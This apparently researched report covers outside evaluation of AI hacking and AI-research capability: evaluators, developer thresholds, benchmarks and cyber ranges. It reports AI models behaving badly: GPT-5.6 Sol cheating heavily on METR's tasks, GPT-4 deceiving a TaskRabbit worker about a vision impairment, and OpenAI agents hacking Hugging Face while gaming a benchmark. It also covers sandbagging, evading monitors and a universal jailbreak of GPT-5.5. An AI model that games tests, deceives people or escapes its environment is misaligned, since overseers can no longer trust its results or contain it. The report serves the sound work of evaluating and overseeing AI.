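# Third-party evaluation of cyber-offence and AI self-improvement capability, and its place in developers' safety decisions

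## What is a third-party evaluation, and who does it?

A third-party evaluation is a test of an AI model by an organisation outside the company that built it. The organisation may be a nonprofit, a private firm or a government institute. Much of this testing concerns whether models can attack computer systems or do the research that produces better AI, two abilities that AI companies' safety policies treat as potentially critical.

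In a typical case from June 2026, Anthropic was about to release its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research nonprofit, tested for skill at AI research. Anthropic then published a system card, the report a developer issues with a model on its capabilities, risks and safeguards. Anthropic concluded in the card that the model remained well below the company's human engineers at automated AI research. The card's overview covered METR's testing in one sentence, which described it as "consistent with this conclusion".

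In the same month, METR (2026) published its own account of a similar evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had supplied the final model, a version that METR describes as "railfree", the model's raw chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning it writes out before answering), a set-up guide, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR ran its suite of software tasks to estimate how long a task the model could complete. The model cheated so often that the estimate was either around 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating, and METR considered neither figure robust. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-run trend in AI capabilities.

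### Evaluations, assessments and red teaming

That episode included both an evaluation and an assessment, as OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines them. An evaluation is a particular test or measurement. An assessment is a broader judgement about whether the evidence supports some claim, and the evidence can include test results, documents, interviews and a review of how the company works. METR's run of software tasks was an evaluation, and its opinion on automated AI research was an assessment that did not rest mainly on the results of those tasks. In ordinary use, "third-party evaluation" covers both.

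Assessments have become more ambitious. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI would let METR and three other groups work with its internal models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers. One of these groups, Apollo Research, studies whether models deceive the people who build and test them. According to the announcement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will judge four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions and that anyone reading a model's reasoning could detect such subversion. No single test could settle these claims. Outsiders with this kind of continuing access to a developer's systems and staff are usually called embedded assessors or embedded evaluators.

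Most outside work is narrower. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sorts the company's arrangements into three forms. In the first, independent evaluation, an outside team tests an early version of a model with its own methods and draws its own conclusions about what the model can do. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI arranged such tests of long-running autonomous work, scheming and deception, laboratory planning in biology, and offensive hacking. The hacking and biology teams tested the model both with and without its safety measures, because refusals would otherwise hide what it could do.

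In a methodology review, the developer runs the experiments, and outsiders read the methods and results and recommend changes. OpenAI chose this form for gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download and retrain. The worry was that an attacker might retrain it to the level that OpenAI calls High in biology or hacking. Testing this required a serious attempt at the retraining, which takes infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the large AI companies have. So OpenAI did the retraining itself and over several weeks showed reviewers its test records and procedure. It changed the final procedure in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for declining others. Such a review can catch a bad method, but it is less independent than running the experiments, because the reviewers depend on the developer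 to have run them faithfully.

The third form is probing by subject-matter experts, who try the model on realistic work from their own field and report through structured surveys. OpenAI's examples come from biology. Panel members worked through their own scenarios from start to finish with ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, then scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. The experts used a helpful-only model, which the developer has trained to answer any request, including harmful ones. OpenAI gives no example of this form for hacking or AI research.

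In red teaming, as OpenAI uses the term, testers attack particular safeguards to see whether they hold, and their attempts supply material for building later evaluations. An independent capability evaluation tests what the model could do without safeguards. In a methodology review, reviewers examine the developer's evidence. In expert probing, specialists try to complete a task with the model, and the result is their opinion of how useful it was.

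The same outside group often does more than one of these at once. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measured the hacking ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 and also attacked its safeguards. OpenAI's terminology has also changed. Its 2023 system card for GPT-4 classed an outside test of the model's autonomy as expert red teaming.

### How a test draws out an ability

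In early evaluations, the evaluator treated the model as a chatbot, asking it a question and marking the answer. Tests of hacking or research ability require the model to act over many steps, running commands, reading the output and trying again. The model needs a harness to do this, which is software that supplies it with tools, memory, retries and instructions. The harness can determine the result. OpenAI gives the example of a harness that tracks progress and retries failed actions, which may let a model finish a task that it never completes with a simpler harness.

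Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's strongest performance. It includes using a good harness, allowing a generous budget of computing time, and removing whatever makes the model refuse. An evaluator who elicits badly will report that a model cannot do something when the test never gave it a fair chance. For a safety decision, underestimating a model's capability is more dangerous than overestimating it.

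Strong elicitation makes results harder for readers to interpret, though, because the tested system is no longer the one that customers use. In *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, OpenAI (2026) pointed out that some outside hacking tests deliberately lower a model's safeguards to measure the underlying capability. A high score in such a test means that the model has the ability. Whether a member of the public can get at it depends on the safeguards, which need a separate test.

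### The first tests, in 2023

The practice took shape in early 2023, when the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. ARC described the work in *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (17 March 2023), now on METR's website. It wanted to know whether a model could gather money and computing power, copy itself and keep going without human help. In one exercise, GPT-4 got a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have a vision impairment. ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at the full task, but it could not retrain the model and never had the version that OpenAI released. ARC's evaluation team became METR, and *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, December 2023) reported in full the team's tests of what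 the paper named "autonomous replication and adaptation". By then some people were calling METR an auditor. METR rejected the description, saying that it had audited neither GPT-4 nor Claude, that the exercises were informal pilots or research collaborations under confidentiality agreements, and that nobody had formally expected them to inform release decisions. METR repeated the caution in 2026, writing that the public should not take its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol for robust formal oversight.

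### The main evaluators

METR remains the main outside tester of AI self-improvement capability, a model's ability to do the research and engineering behind better models. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Between March 2023 and September 2026, METR listed fifteen reports on individual models or small groups of them. Twelve were partnerships with the developer. The other three had no company involvement and covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which publish model weights for anyone to download. METR can test an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic only if the company gives it access. METR has also moved towards assessments, and its *Featured Research* page lists seven pieces of wider work between October 2025 and August 2026,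 including reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, an attempt to defeat Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents, and an investigation of a hacking incident at OpenAI.

Apollo Research tests for sandbagging, when a model deliberately underperforms, and evaluation awareness, when a model recognises that it is being tested. It does not primarily measure hacking or research skill, but its work matters here because if a model did hide its abilities from testers, low scores from every other evaluator would no longer be reassuring.

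Irregular, a private firm formerly called Pattern Labs, specialises in offensive hacking. It tested GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI gave Irregular's hacking tests a separate section in the GPT-5.5 system card. The card also has sections on biological capability tests by the US government and by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works only on biology.

The British government set up AISI after the first international AI safety summit in 2023. *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit, called it the best-funded government agency focused on regularly evaluating powerful models. AISI's published hacking tests go well beyond short exercises. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that AISI found GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network in 32 steps, which AISI estimated would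 take a human expert 20 hours.

Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and in 2026 took the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI reported giving the US institute early access to its o3 model for tests of hacking and biological capability, and giving AISI access for tests that included hacking and chemistry. The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, put CAISSI's budget in November 2026 at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's, and reported that the center had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

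### What outsiders might add

Developers test their own models for the same abilities, often with more computing power and always with better access. OpenAI says it brings in outside evaluators because a company can miss things and can convince itself of a comfortable answer. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) gives the more practical reason that outsiders bring specialist knowledge and can think of new ways to probe a system.

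The work on GPT-5.5 supports this up to a point. After six hours of expert effort, AISI found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern of attack that got past the model's safeguards on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI reported that it had fixed the problem and that its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed this, but AISI was unable to verify the final configuration. Shakeel Hashim objected in Transformer that the public had only the company's word, and that the company had no obligation to listen to AISI. He seems right on both counts, though the first complaint is about a test that AISI could not finish. An outside group still found a serious weakness before release and the developer responded to it, which is a gain even though nobody independent confirmed the fix.

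People who run these tests also disagree about how much the results reveal. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to show that results hold outside the particular settings tested. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, still counted evaluations among the best evidence the industry has on the safety of its models. The two views are compatible because there is little other evidence.

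### Why hacking and AI research count as critical

Developers judge whether an ability is critical using a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. METR compared twelve such policies and found common elements, including capability thresholds, security for model weights and limits on deployment. OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical capability, cyber-offence and AI self-improvement, and its highest level is "Critical".

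Hacking ability is dangerous because a released model would give the same skill to everyone who can get round its safeguards. It is also dangerous when nobody intends an attack, because developers run powerful models inside closed test environments and on internal networks, and a model that is good at hacking is also good at escaping from them. In one such case, reported by Tom's Guide in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, OpenAI's internal agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a hacking benchmark.

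The harm from AI self-improvement is less direct. If a model makes AI research progress much faster, every other dangerous ability, including hacking, may arrive sooner, leaving developers and governments less time to build safeguards. The developer is also the first user. Internal deployment, a company's use of a model in its own work, often begins before public release, so a test timed to the release can come after the model has started speeding up research.

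The two abilities also combine. A model working on its developer's research has access to code and computing systems, and its hacking skill limits what it could do with that access if it pursued something its developer did not want. METR gives this as its reason for testing GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities more than its alignment (whether its aims match its developer's). METR thinks capability is still the more important limit on a catastrophic loss of control, and that a model's inability to carry out a harmful plan is reassuring whatever its inclinations. It expects that reassurance to weaken as models improve. It also thinks a traditional pre-release test cannot establish whether a model has merely learned to evade its developer's monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

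## What level of capability counts as critical?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a Critical capability creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model with High capability. A model with Critical capability also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

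These definitions date from April 2025, and OpenAI was still applying the one for hacking in September 2026. Other developers write their own definitions. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists the hacking thresholds of six member companies as of January 2026. Anthropic rewrote its policy the following month, so its entry reflects the earlier version. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and has them for AI research as well as hacking.

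The definitions refer repeatedly to zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker does not yet know about, and to hardened targets, which are systems with strong defences.

| Developer and level | What the model can do | Safeguard it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | High-standard security controls; protection against misuse before outside release; protection against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use |
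| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Finds zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems and builds working exploits without human help, or devises and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from only a high-level goal | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm at a severe scale | Further assessment, stronger safeguards or both |
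| Anthropic, cyber operations (January 2026) | Significantly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by finding new chains of zero-day exploits or writing complex malware | Further assessment, stronger safeguards or both |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, High | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024 | High-standard security controls |
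| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, Critical | Fully automates AI research, shown either by a superhuman research-scientist agent or by a generation of model improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |
| Anthropic, AI research (February 2026 wording, since revised) | Compresses two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one | Further assessment, stronger safeguards or both |

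The Forum says in general terms that thresholds in such frameworks trigger "further assessment, stronger safeguards or both". OpenAI is more specific. The only safeguard it lists for High self-improvement capability is security, meaning protection against theft of the model and similar breaches. OpenAI treats that level mainly as an early warning. By the time a model reaches it, OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it would need at Critical.

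### Where the companies agree on hacking

The Frontier Model Forum found that its members' cyber thresholds were mostly variations on two ideas: a model that significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that can carry out an attack from beginning to end with no human involved. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-days as a major marker, because finding a new way into a system takes considerably more skill than exploiting a known one.

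The frameworks agree less on the details. Amazon's threshold concerns a moderately skilled attacker with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive hacking, while Microsoft has four levels, several of which concern attackers with low skill. The frameworks generally leave out what a model would do for highly skilled and well-funded groups, although the Forum concedes that such groups may be able to cause the greatest harm. It also concedes that nobody has defined "significant" help. Each developer has to judge that for itself, which makes it hard to compare one company's "below threshold" with another's.

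### What makes a threshold testable

OpenAI will formally track a capability only if it can build or adopt tests whose results closely reflect the potential for severe harm. To run such tests, an outside evaluator needs a definition that specifies a recognisable task, a known target, how much human help the model gets and how to tell whether it succeeded.

Meta's first cyber threshold is the automated compromise, from start to finish, of a corporate-scale network that follows best practice, with fully patched software and logins that require more than a password. An evaluator can build a similar network in a cyber range, a simulated environment where a model can safely attempt a multi-step attack, and see whether the model gets in. Google DeepMind's level is much harder to test because it depends on expected harm in the world. Besides running the model, a tester would need to know who the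 attackers are, what they could already do without it, and how well their victims defend themselves.

Some parts of OpenAI's Critical level for hacking are easier to verify than others. Evaluators can test whether an exploit works and check the test log to see whether a person helped. But OpenAI has not said how many systems count as "many". The Forum also found limited agreement on best practice in security, so two competent evaluators could disagree about whether a target was hardened.

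Most tests measure these capabilities only by proxy. OpenAI first runs automated evaluations, each with a preset score that suggests a model may have reached a threshold. If the result is unclear, its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, can ask for a "deep dive", which may include work by third-party evaluators. The committee then weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders, who decide. Even a high score on an outside test therefore doesn't automatically change a model's classification.

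There is good reason not to tie the classification to one score. Capture-the-flag exercises, for example, are self-contained hacking puzzles solved by retrieving a hidden string. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 76% three months later. The increase was a clear warning that models were getting better at hacking, but neither score measures whether the model could break into a defended company network and stay there unnoticed.

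Low scores can be more informative than high ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to satisfy Californian and European law, notes that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them does not establish that it has. A model that fails at basic exploits is unlikely to be able to take over a hardened network, but one that succeeds at them may still be unable to do so. In July 2026, OpenAI used this reasoning to place GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra below Critical. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the models could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets in testing.

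That inference is only as reliable as the elicitation behind it. OpenAI regards the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since better tools and instructions may later draw out more.

The Forum proposes combining several kinds of evidence. It suggests testing whether a model does significantly better than other available resources at these bottlenecks: planning an attack, finding a zero-day, developing complex malware, gaining wider access inside a system, and attacking a hardened target without help. It does not yet know which combination of results would be enough.

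### A model's ability and a company's pace

The AI research thresholds also have a problem that better tests cannot fix: some describe what a model can do, while others describe how fast a company's research is progressing.

A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement through either an ability or a rate of progress. The ability is to act as a superhuman research-scientist agent, though OpenAI names no particular task that would demonstrate it. For the rate, OpenAI's example is an improvement as large as the one from its o1 model to its o3 model, achieved in four weeks. At a fivefold speed-up, this implies that an equivalent improvement took about 20 weeks in 2024. The company would have to sustain the faster rate for several months.

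No test of a single model can establish how much it accelerates AI development, because the same model might speed up progress much more at a company with plenty of computing power than at one without it. To check a claimed acceleration, an outsider would need the dates of successive models, records of the computing power and staff behind them, and an agreed definition of a model generation. OpenAI calls the rate of progress a lagging indicator, and the acceleration would have been under way for months before anyone could confirm it.

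OpenAI defines its High level by the effect on its own researchers compared with 2024, although the level looks more like an ability because it refers to a research engineer whose work an evaluator could imitate in a test. Benchmark results are evidence about the effect on researchers but don't measure it, and the 2024 baseline gets harder to reconstruct as people's working habits change.

Anthropic once divided its AI research threshold into two levels, according to a March 2025 company note quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering. The first was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work, which outsiders could plausibly test. The second was defined by a pace, as the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling means, roughly, growth in computing power together with gains in how efficiently developers use it.

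In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, Anthropic described the acceleration as two years of progress compressed into one. Readers noticed that this could mean either that AI doubles the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities or that it doubles researchers' productivity. Anthropic acknowledged the ambiguity in its notes on version 3.1, supplied a clearer definition and called the change minor.

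The two readings can lead to quite different conclusions. Suppose researchers spend half of a project waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes them twice as fast at everything else, the project takes three-quarters as long and progress speeds up by a third. The company has then crossed the threshold on the productivity reading but is not close on the progress reading. An outsider who found that Anthropic's engineers had doubled their output would have needed to know which reading applied before judging whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

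The wording of thresholds also changes over time. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold for automating AI research among the policy changes since the previous report. Anyone comparing a third-party finding with Anthropic's threshold therefore has to check the date of both.

OpenAI's legal framework avoids the problem by describing model abilities throughout. Its top tier for loss of control is a model that outperforms the most expert humans on most complex projects, works alone for extended periods, and can evade human control without monitors reliably noticing. Testing for these abilities would be very difficult. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except for risks related to self-improvement.

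### Reached, treated as reached, and cannot rule out

Developers describe a model's position relative to a capability threshold in several ways that are easy to confuse. When a developer says a model has reached the threshold, it is claiming that the evidence shows the model has the ability. When it says it cannot rule this out, it is making the weaker claim that the tests were too easy or too few, or the results too close to the threshold, to exclude the ability. Treating a model as having reached the threshold is a decision about safeguards, which a company can make without being sure the model has the ability.

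OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. In December 2025 it was planning as though each new model could reach the High capability level in cyber, Axios reported. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, staff should start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. If a model seems to be underperforming on purpose, one response OpenAI suggests is to use a conservative upper estimate of its actual capability.

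This is sensible, since underestimating a model is the more dangerous mistake, but it changes what the label means. The public can learn from "Treated as High" which safeguards apply, but not much about what the model did in a test. So an evaluator who reports that the model failed at some attack has not necessarily contradicted the developer.

OpenAI's wording is not always consistent. In July 2026 the company wrote that it was "treating" all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cyber. A month later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) described GPT-5.6 Sol as having been assessed at the High threshold, which sounds like a finding. The same post said that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in its next model, Astra. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company believed that Astra met the Critical threshold.

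Anthropic's position is less clear from outside. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported in November that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The Swedish site labels the article as written by AI and lists only the headline and introduction of a *Financial Times* story as its source. This evidence is weak, but it is enough to make it unwise to assume that Anthropic has activated none of the policy.

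### The developers write the rules

One objection is that each company sets the level at which its own model becomes too dangerous, and can change it. Companies revise these policies, sometimes substantially. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped distinguishing between low and medium risk. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) described the update as the first since the framework appeared in December 2023.

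The same revision allowed OpenAI to adjust the safeguards its thresholds require if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. Even under these conditions, a competitor's conduct can weaken the safeguards a threshold requires without any change to the threshold's wording.

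The companies' reasons for revising are respectable. OpenAI explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it was improving models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed tests that could keep up. Anthropic (2026) said that it had learned a great deal about its policy's benefits and shortcomings from more than two years of using it. According to *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*, one lesson was growing uncertainty about how to tell when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. That uncertainty is believable given how vague some of the definitions are, and a company that refused to fix an ambiguous rule would deserve criticism too.

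The timing of OpenAI's framework update is harder to defend. Its 2025 framework required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but it had not yet specified them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the revision, pointed out the gap. OpenAI said at the time that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after finding that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, OpenAI had still not made the update. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it would extend the framework to cover safeguards during training as well as deployment, because the models and the environments they run in had changed. It designated Astra as Critical two weeks later.

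OpenAI set out safeguards for critical capabilities in the same announcement, so it can argue that it had specified them by then. But outsiders had no earlier published standard for a Critical model to check those safeguards against.

The rules have continued to change since. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and said that the company was still working on a framework to codify this. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before public release. This makes any single capability threshold less important and the quality of each review more important.

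The law provides a modest check on changes to thresholds. OpenAI has committed to publishing material changes to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, with its justification, within 30 days. This makes it harder to change a threshold quietly, but it does not require anyone outside the company to agree to the change.

Shared thresholds would answer the objection more directly, and OpenAI has begun to ask for them. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, wanted developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of common capability thresholds. They suggested basing these partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026),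 citing TechCrunch, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

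## How do outsiders test cyber-offence capability?

Outside evaluators test hacking ability with exercises that range from short puzzles to attacks on a whole simulated company network. The puzzles are easy to mark and repeat, but each one tests only a few skills. Attacking a simulated network is closer to a real attack, but the network can take months to build. During 2026, many exercises of both kinds became too easy for the best models.

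### Capture-the-flag tasks

In a capture-the-flag task, the model gets a target system with a weakness, some tools, and a limit on how many tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) it may use. It succeeds only if it retrieves a hidden string. Nobody has to judge the quality of the attempt, so an evaluator can run many of these tasks and compare models released years apart.

AISI grades its tasks by the experience a human would need to solve them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (AISI, July 2026) describes the 70 tasks it uses for comparisons over time. Eighteen suit people with a technical background who know little about security, such as data analysts. Another 25 are for apprentices with one to three years' experience in security, 19 are for practitioners with three to ten years, and 8 are for experts with more than ten. The tasks cover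 finding and exploiting flaws, working out what a program does without its source code, web security and cryptography.

Models have moved up these levels quickly. Success on apprentice tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to the British Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. No model could complete any expert tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026).

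A model that scores 73% on expert tasks has many of the separate skills an attack would use, but the score doesn't show that it can match a security expert. The author of each puzzle has already planted a weakness and narrowed down where to look, whereas someone attacking a real system has to decide what is worth trying and when to give up.

Irregular has a similar set of 22 short exercises, called Atomic Challenges. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (Irregular, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of them at least once. Astra averaged 100% in two of the three areas, simulated network attacks and vulnerability research, so those exercises can no longer show any improvement. In the third, evasion (avoiding detection), it averaged 52%, compared with 51% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

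### The cyber time horizon

AISI also uses its short tasks to estimate a time horizon for hacking. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, by timing people on more than a third of the tasks and collecting expert estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's success rates across all the tasks to estimate the length of task the model would complete 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives an estimate of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

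In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Over a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI said it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster trend or an isolated jump.

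AISI could not say exactly how far the two models had exceeded the trends, because its tasks were too short. Only six would take a human eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. To calculate a model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, an evaluator needs some tasks that the model fails. AISI had few such tasks, and it had those only because it capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, which lowers scores. Without the cap, AISI said, success rates were too high for it to calculate a horizon.

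The trend up to February is better evidence than the horizon of any recent model. AISI's estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when it left out one model at a time. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that worked with ten professional security experts, found that the horizon for offensive hacking had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. These results agree fairly well, but they are not fully independent. Lyptus based its study on METR's method, and all three organisations assume that the time a task takes a human is a reasonable guide to how hard it is for a model. AISI concedes that this is inexact, since models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly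 and easily complete others that people find hard.

Lyptus also estimated a time horizon of roughly three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, but at a 50% success rate, so its estimate isn't comparable with AISI's figures, which use an 80% success rate.

### Finding and exploiting flaws in real software

Exploit development tests measure whether a model can turn a known flaw in a real product into something an attacker could use. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 tasks based on recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model gets the vulnerability and has to build a working exploit. It earns credit for milestones, from making the software crash to running code of the attacker's choice, which is the most severe outcome.

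In July, CAISI (2026), as the American institute was then called, and AISI used the benchmark to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. K3 scored 32%, ahead of the 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable model at hacking among those with downloadable weights. But K3 did not reach the final milestone on any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20. The overall score alone would not have shown that K3 could do a good part of the work of building an exploit but never finished one.

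CAISI normally combines several benchmarks into a single score for hacking ability. Its approach borrows from item response theory, a method from educational testing that uses one set of answers to estimate both how hard each question is and how able each candidate is. A gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise an even chance of success to about 91%. This lets CAISI compare models that took different tests, but the score is less certain for a model that took few. K3's score came from ExploitBench alone, because the way K3 was hosted limited what the institutes could run.

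Irregular uses FrontierCyber to test whether models can also find new flaws, which is the major marker in most developers' thresholds. FrontierCyber is a set of 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. The model gets a concrete objective that Irregular can verify, with no planted flaw and no intended route. Some challenges require the model to find a new vulnerability, and others can be solved by exploiting a known one in a realistic set-up.

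GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular groups the challenges by predicted difficulty. Astra's success rate was 63% on Easy challenges, 30% on Medium and 39% on Hard, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any in the top group, Elite. The predictions evidently don't match how difficult the challenges are for models, since both models did better on Hard than on Medium. The rise in the total is more informative than the difficulty level at which a model stops solving challenges.

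During the tests Astra found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system and one in a common browser, and Irregular is reporting them to the organisations responsible. These findings are stronger evidence than a benchmark score because the flaws were in products that people use. However, Irregular had switched off one of the browser's main protections, and under ordinary settings an attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past it. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

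A failure on a test like this is hard to interpret, because nobody knows whether the target contains a flaw that anyone could find. Apparent successes need checking too. In July 2026 AISI published the results of having several models look for flaws in its own live cloud systems. The models found critical flaws that AISI had not known about, and the best models combined several flaws to reach data they should not have been able to see. Reading the source code produced the most reports of serious flaws, but an engineer who knew the system judged many of these flaws to be less serious than reported, or impossible to exploit, so counting a model's reports would have overstated its ability. Irregular avoids this problem by requiring the model to achieve something with the flaw.

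### The Last Ones

A model can be good at every kind of step in an attack and still fail to link them into a complete attack. AISI built its cyber ranges to test for this. The best known, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network, as though an attacker had already got in, and has to take control of the whole network through a chain of 32 steps. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt has a budget of 100 million tokens. AISI counts an attempt as successful if the model completes the chain without human help, and otherwise records how many steps it completed.

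In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

A month later, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview had completed the first range in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The newer checkpoint also completed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower tests attacks on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The earlier checkpoint had failed that range because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so AISI learned little about how well it could attack the industrial ones.

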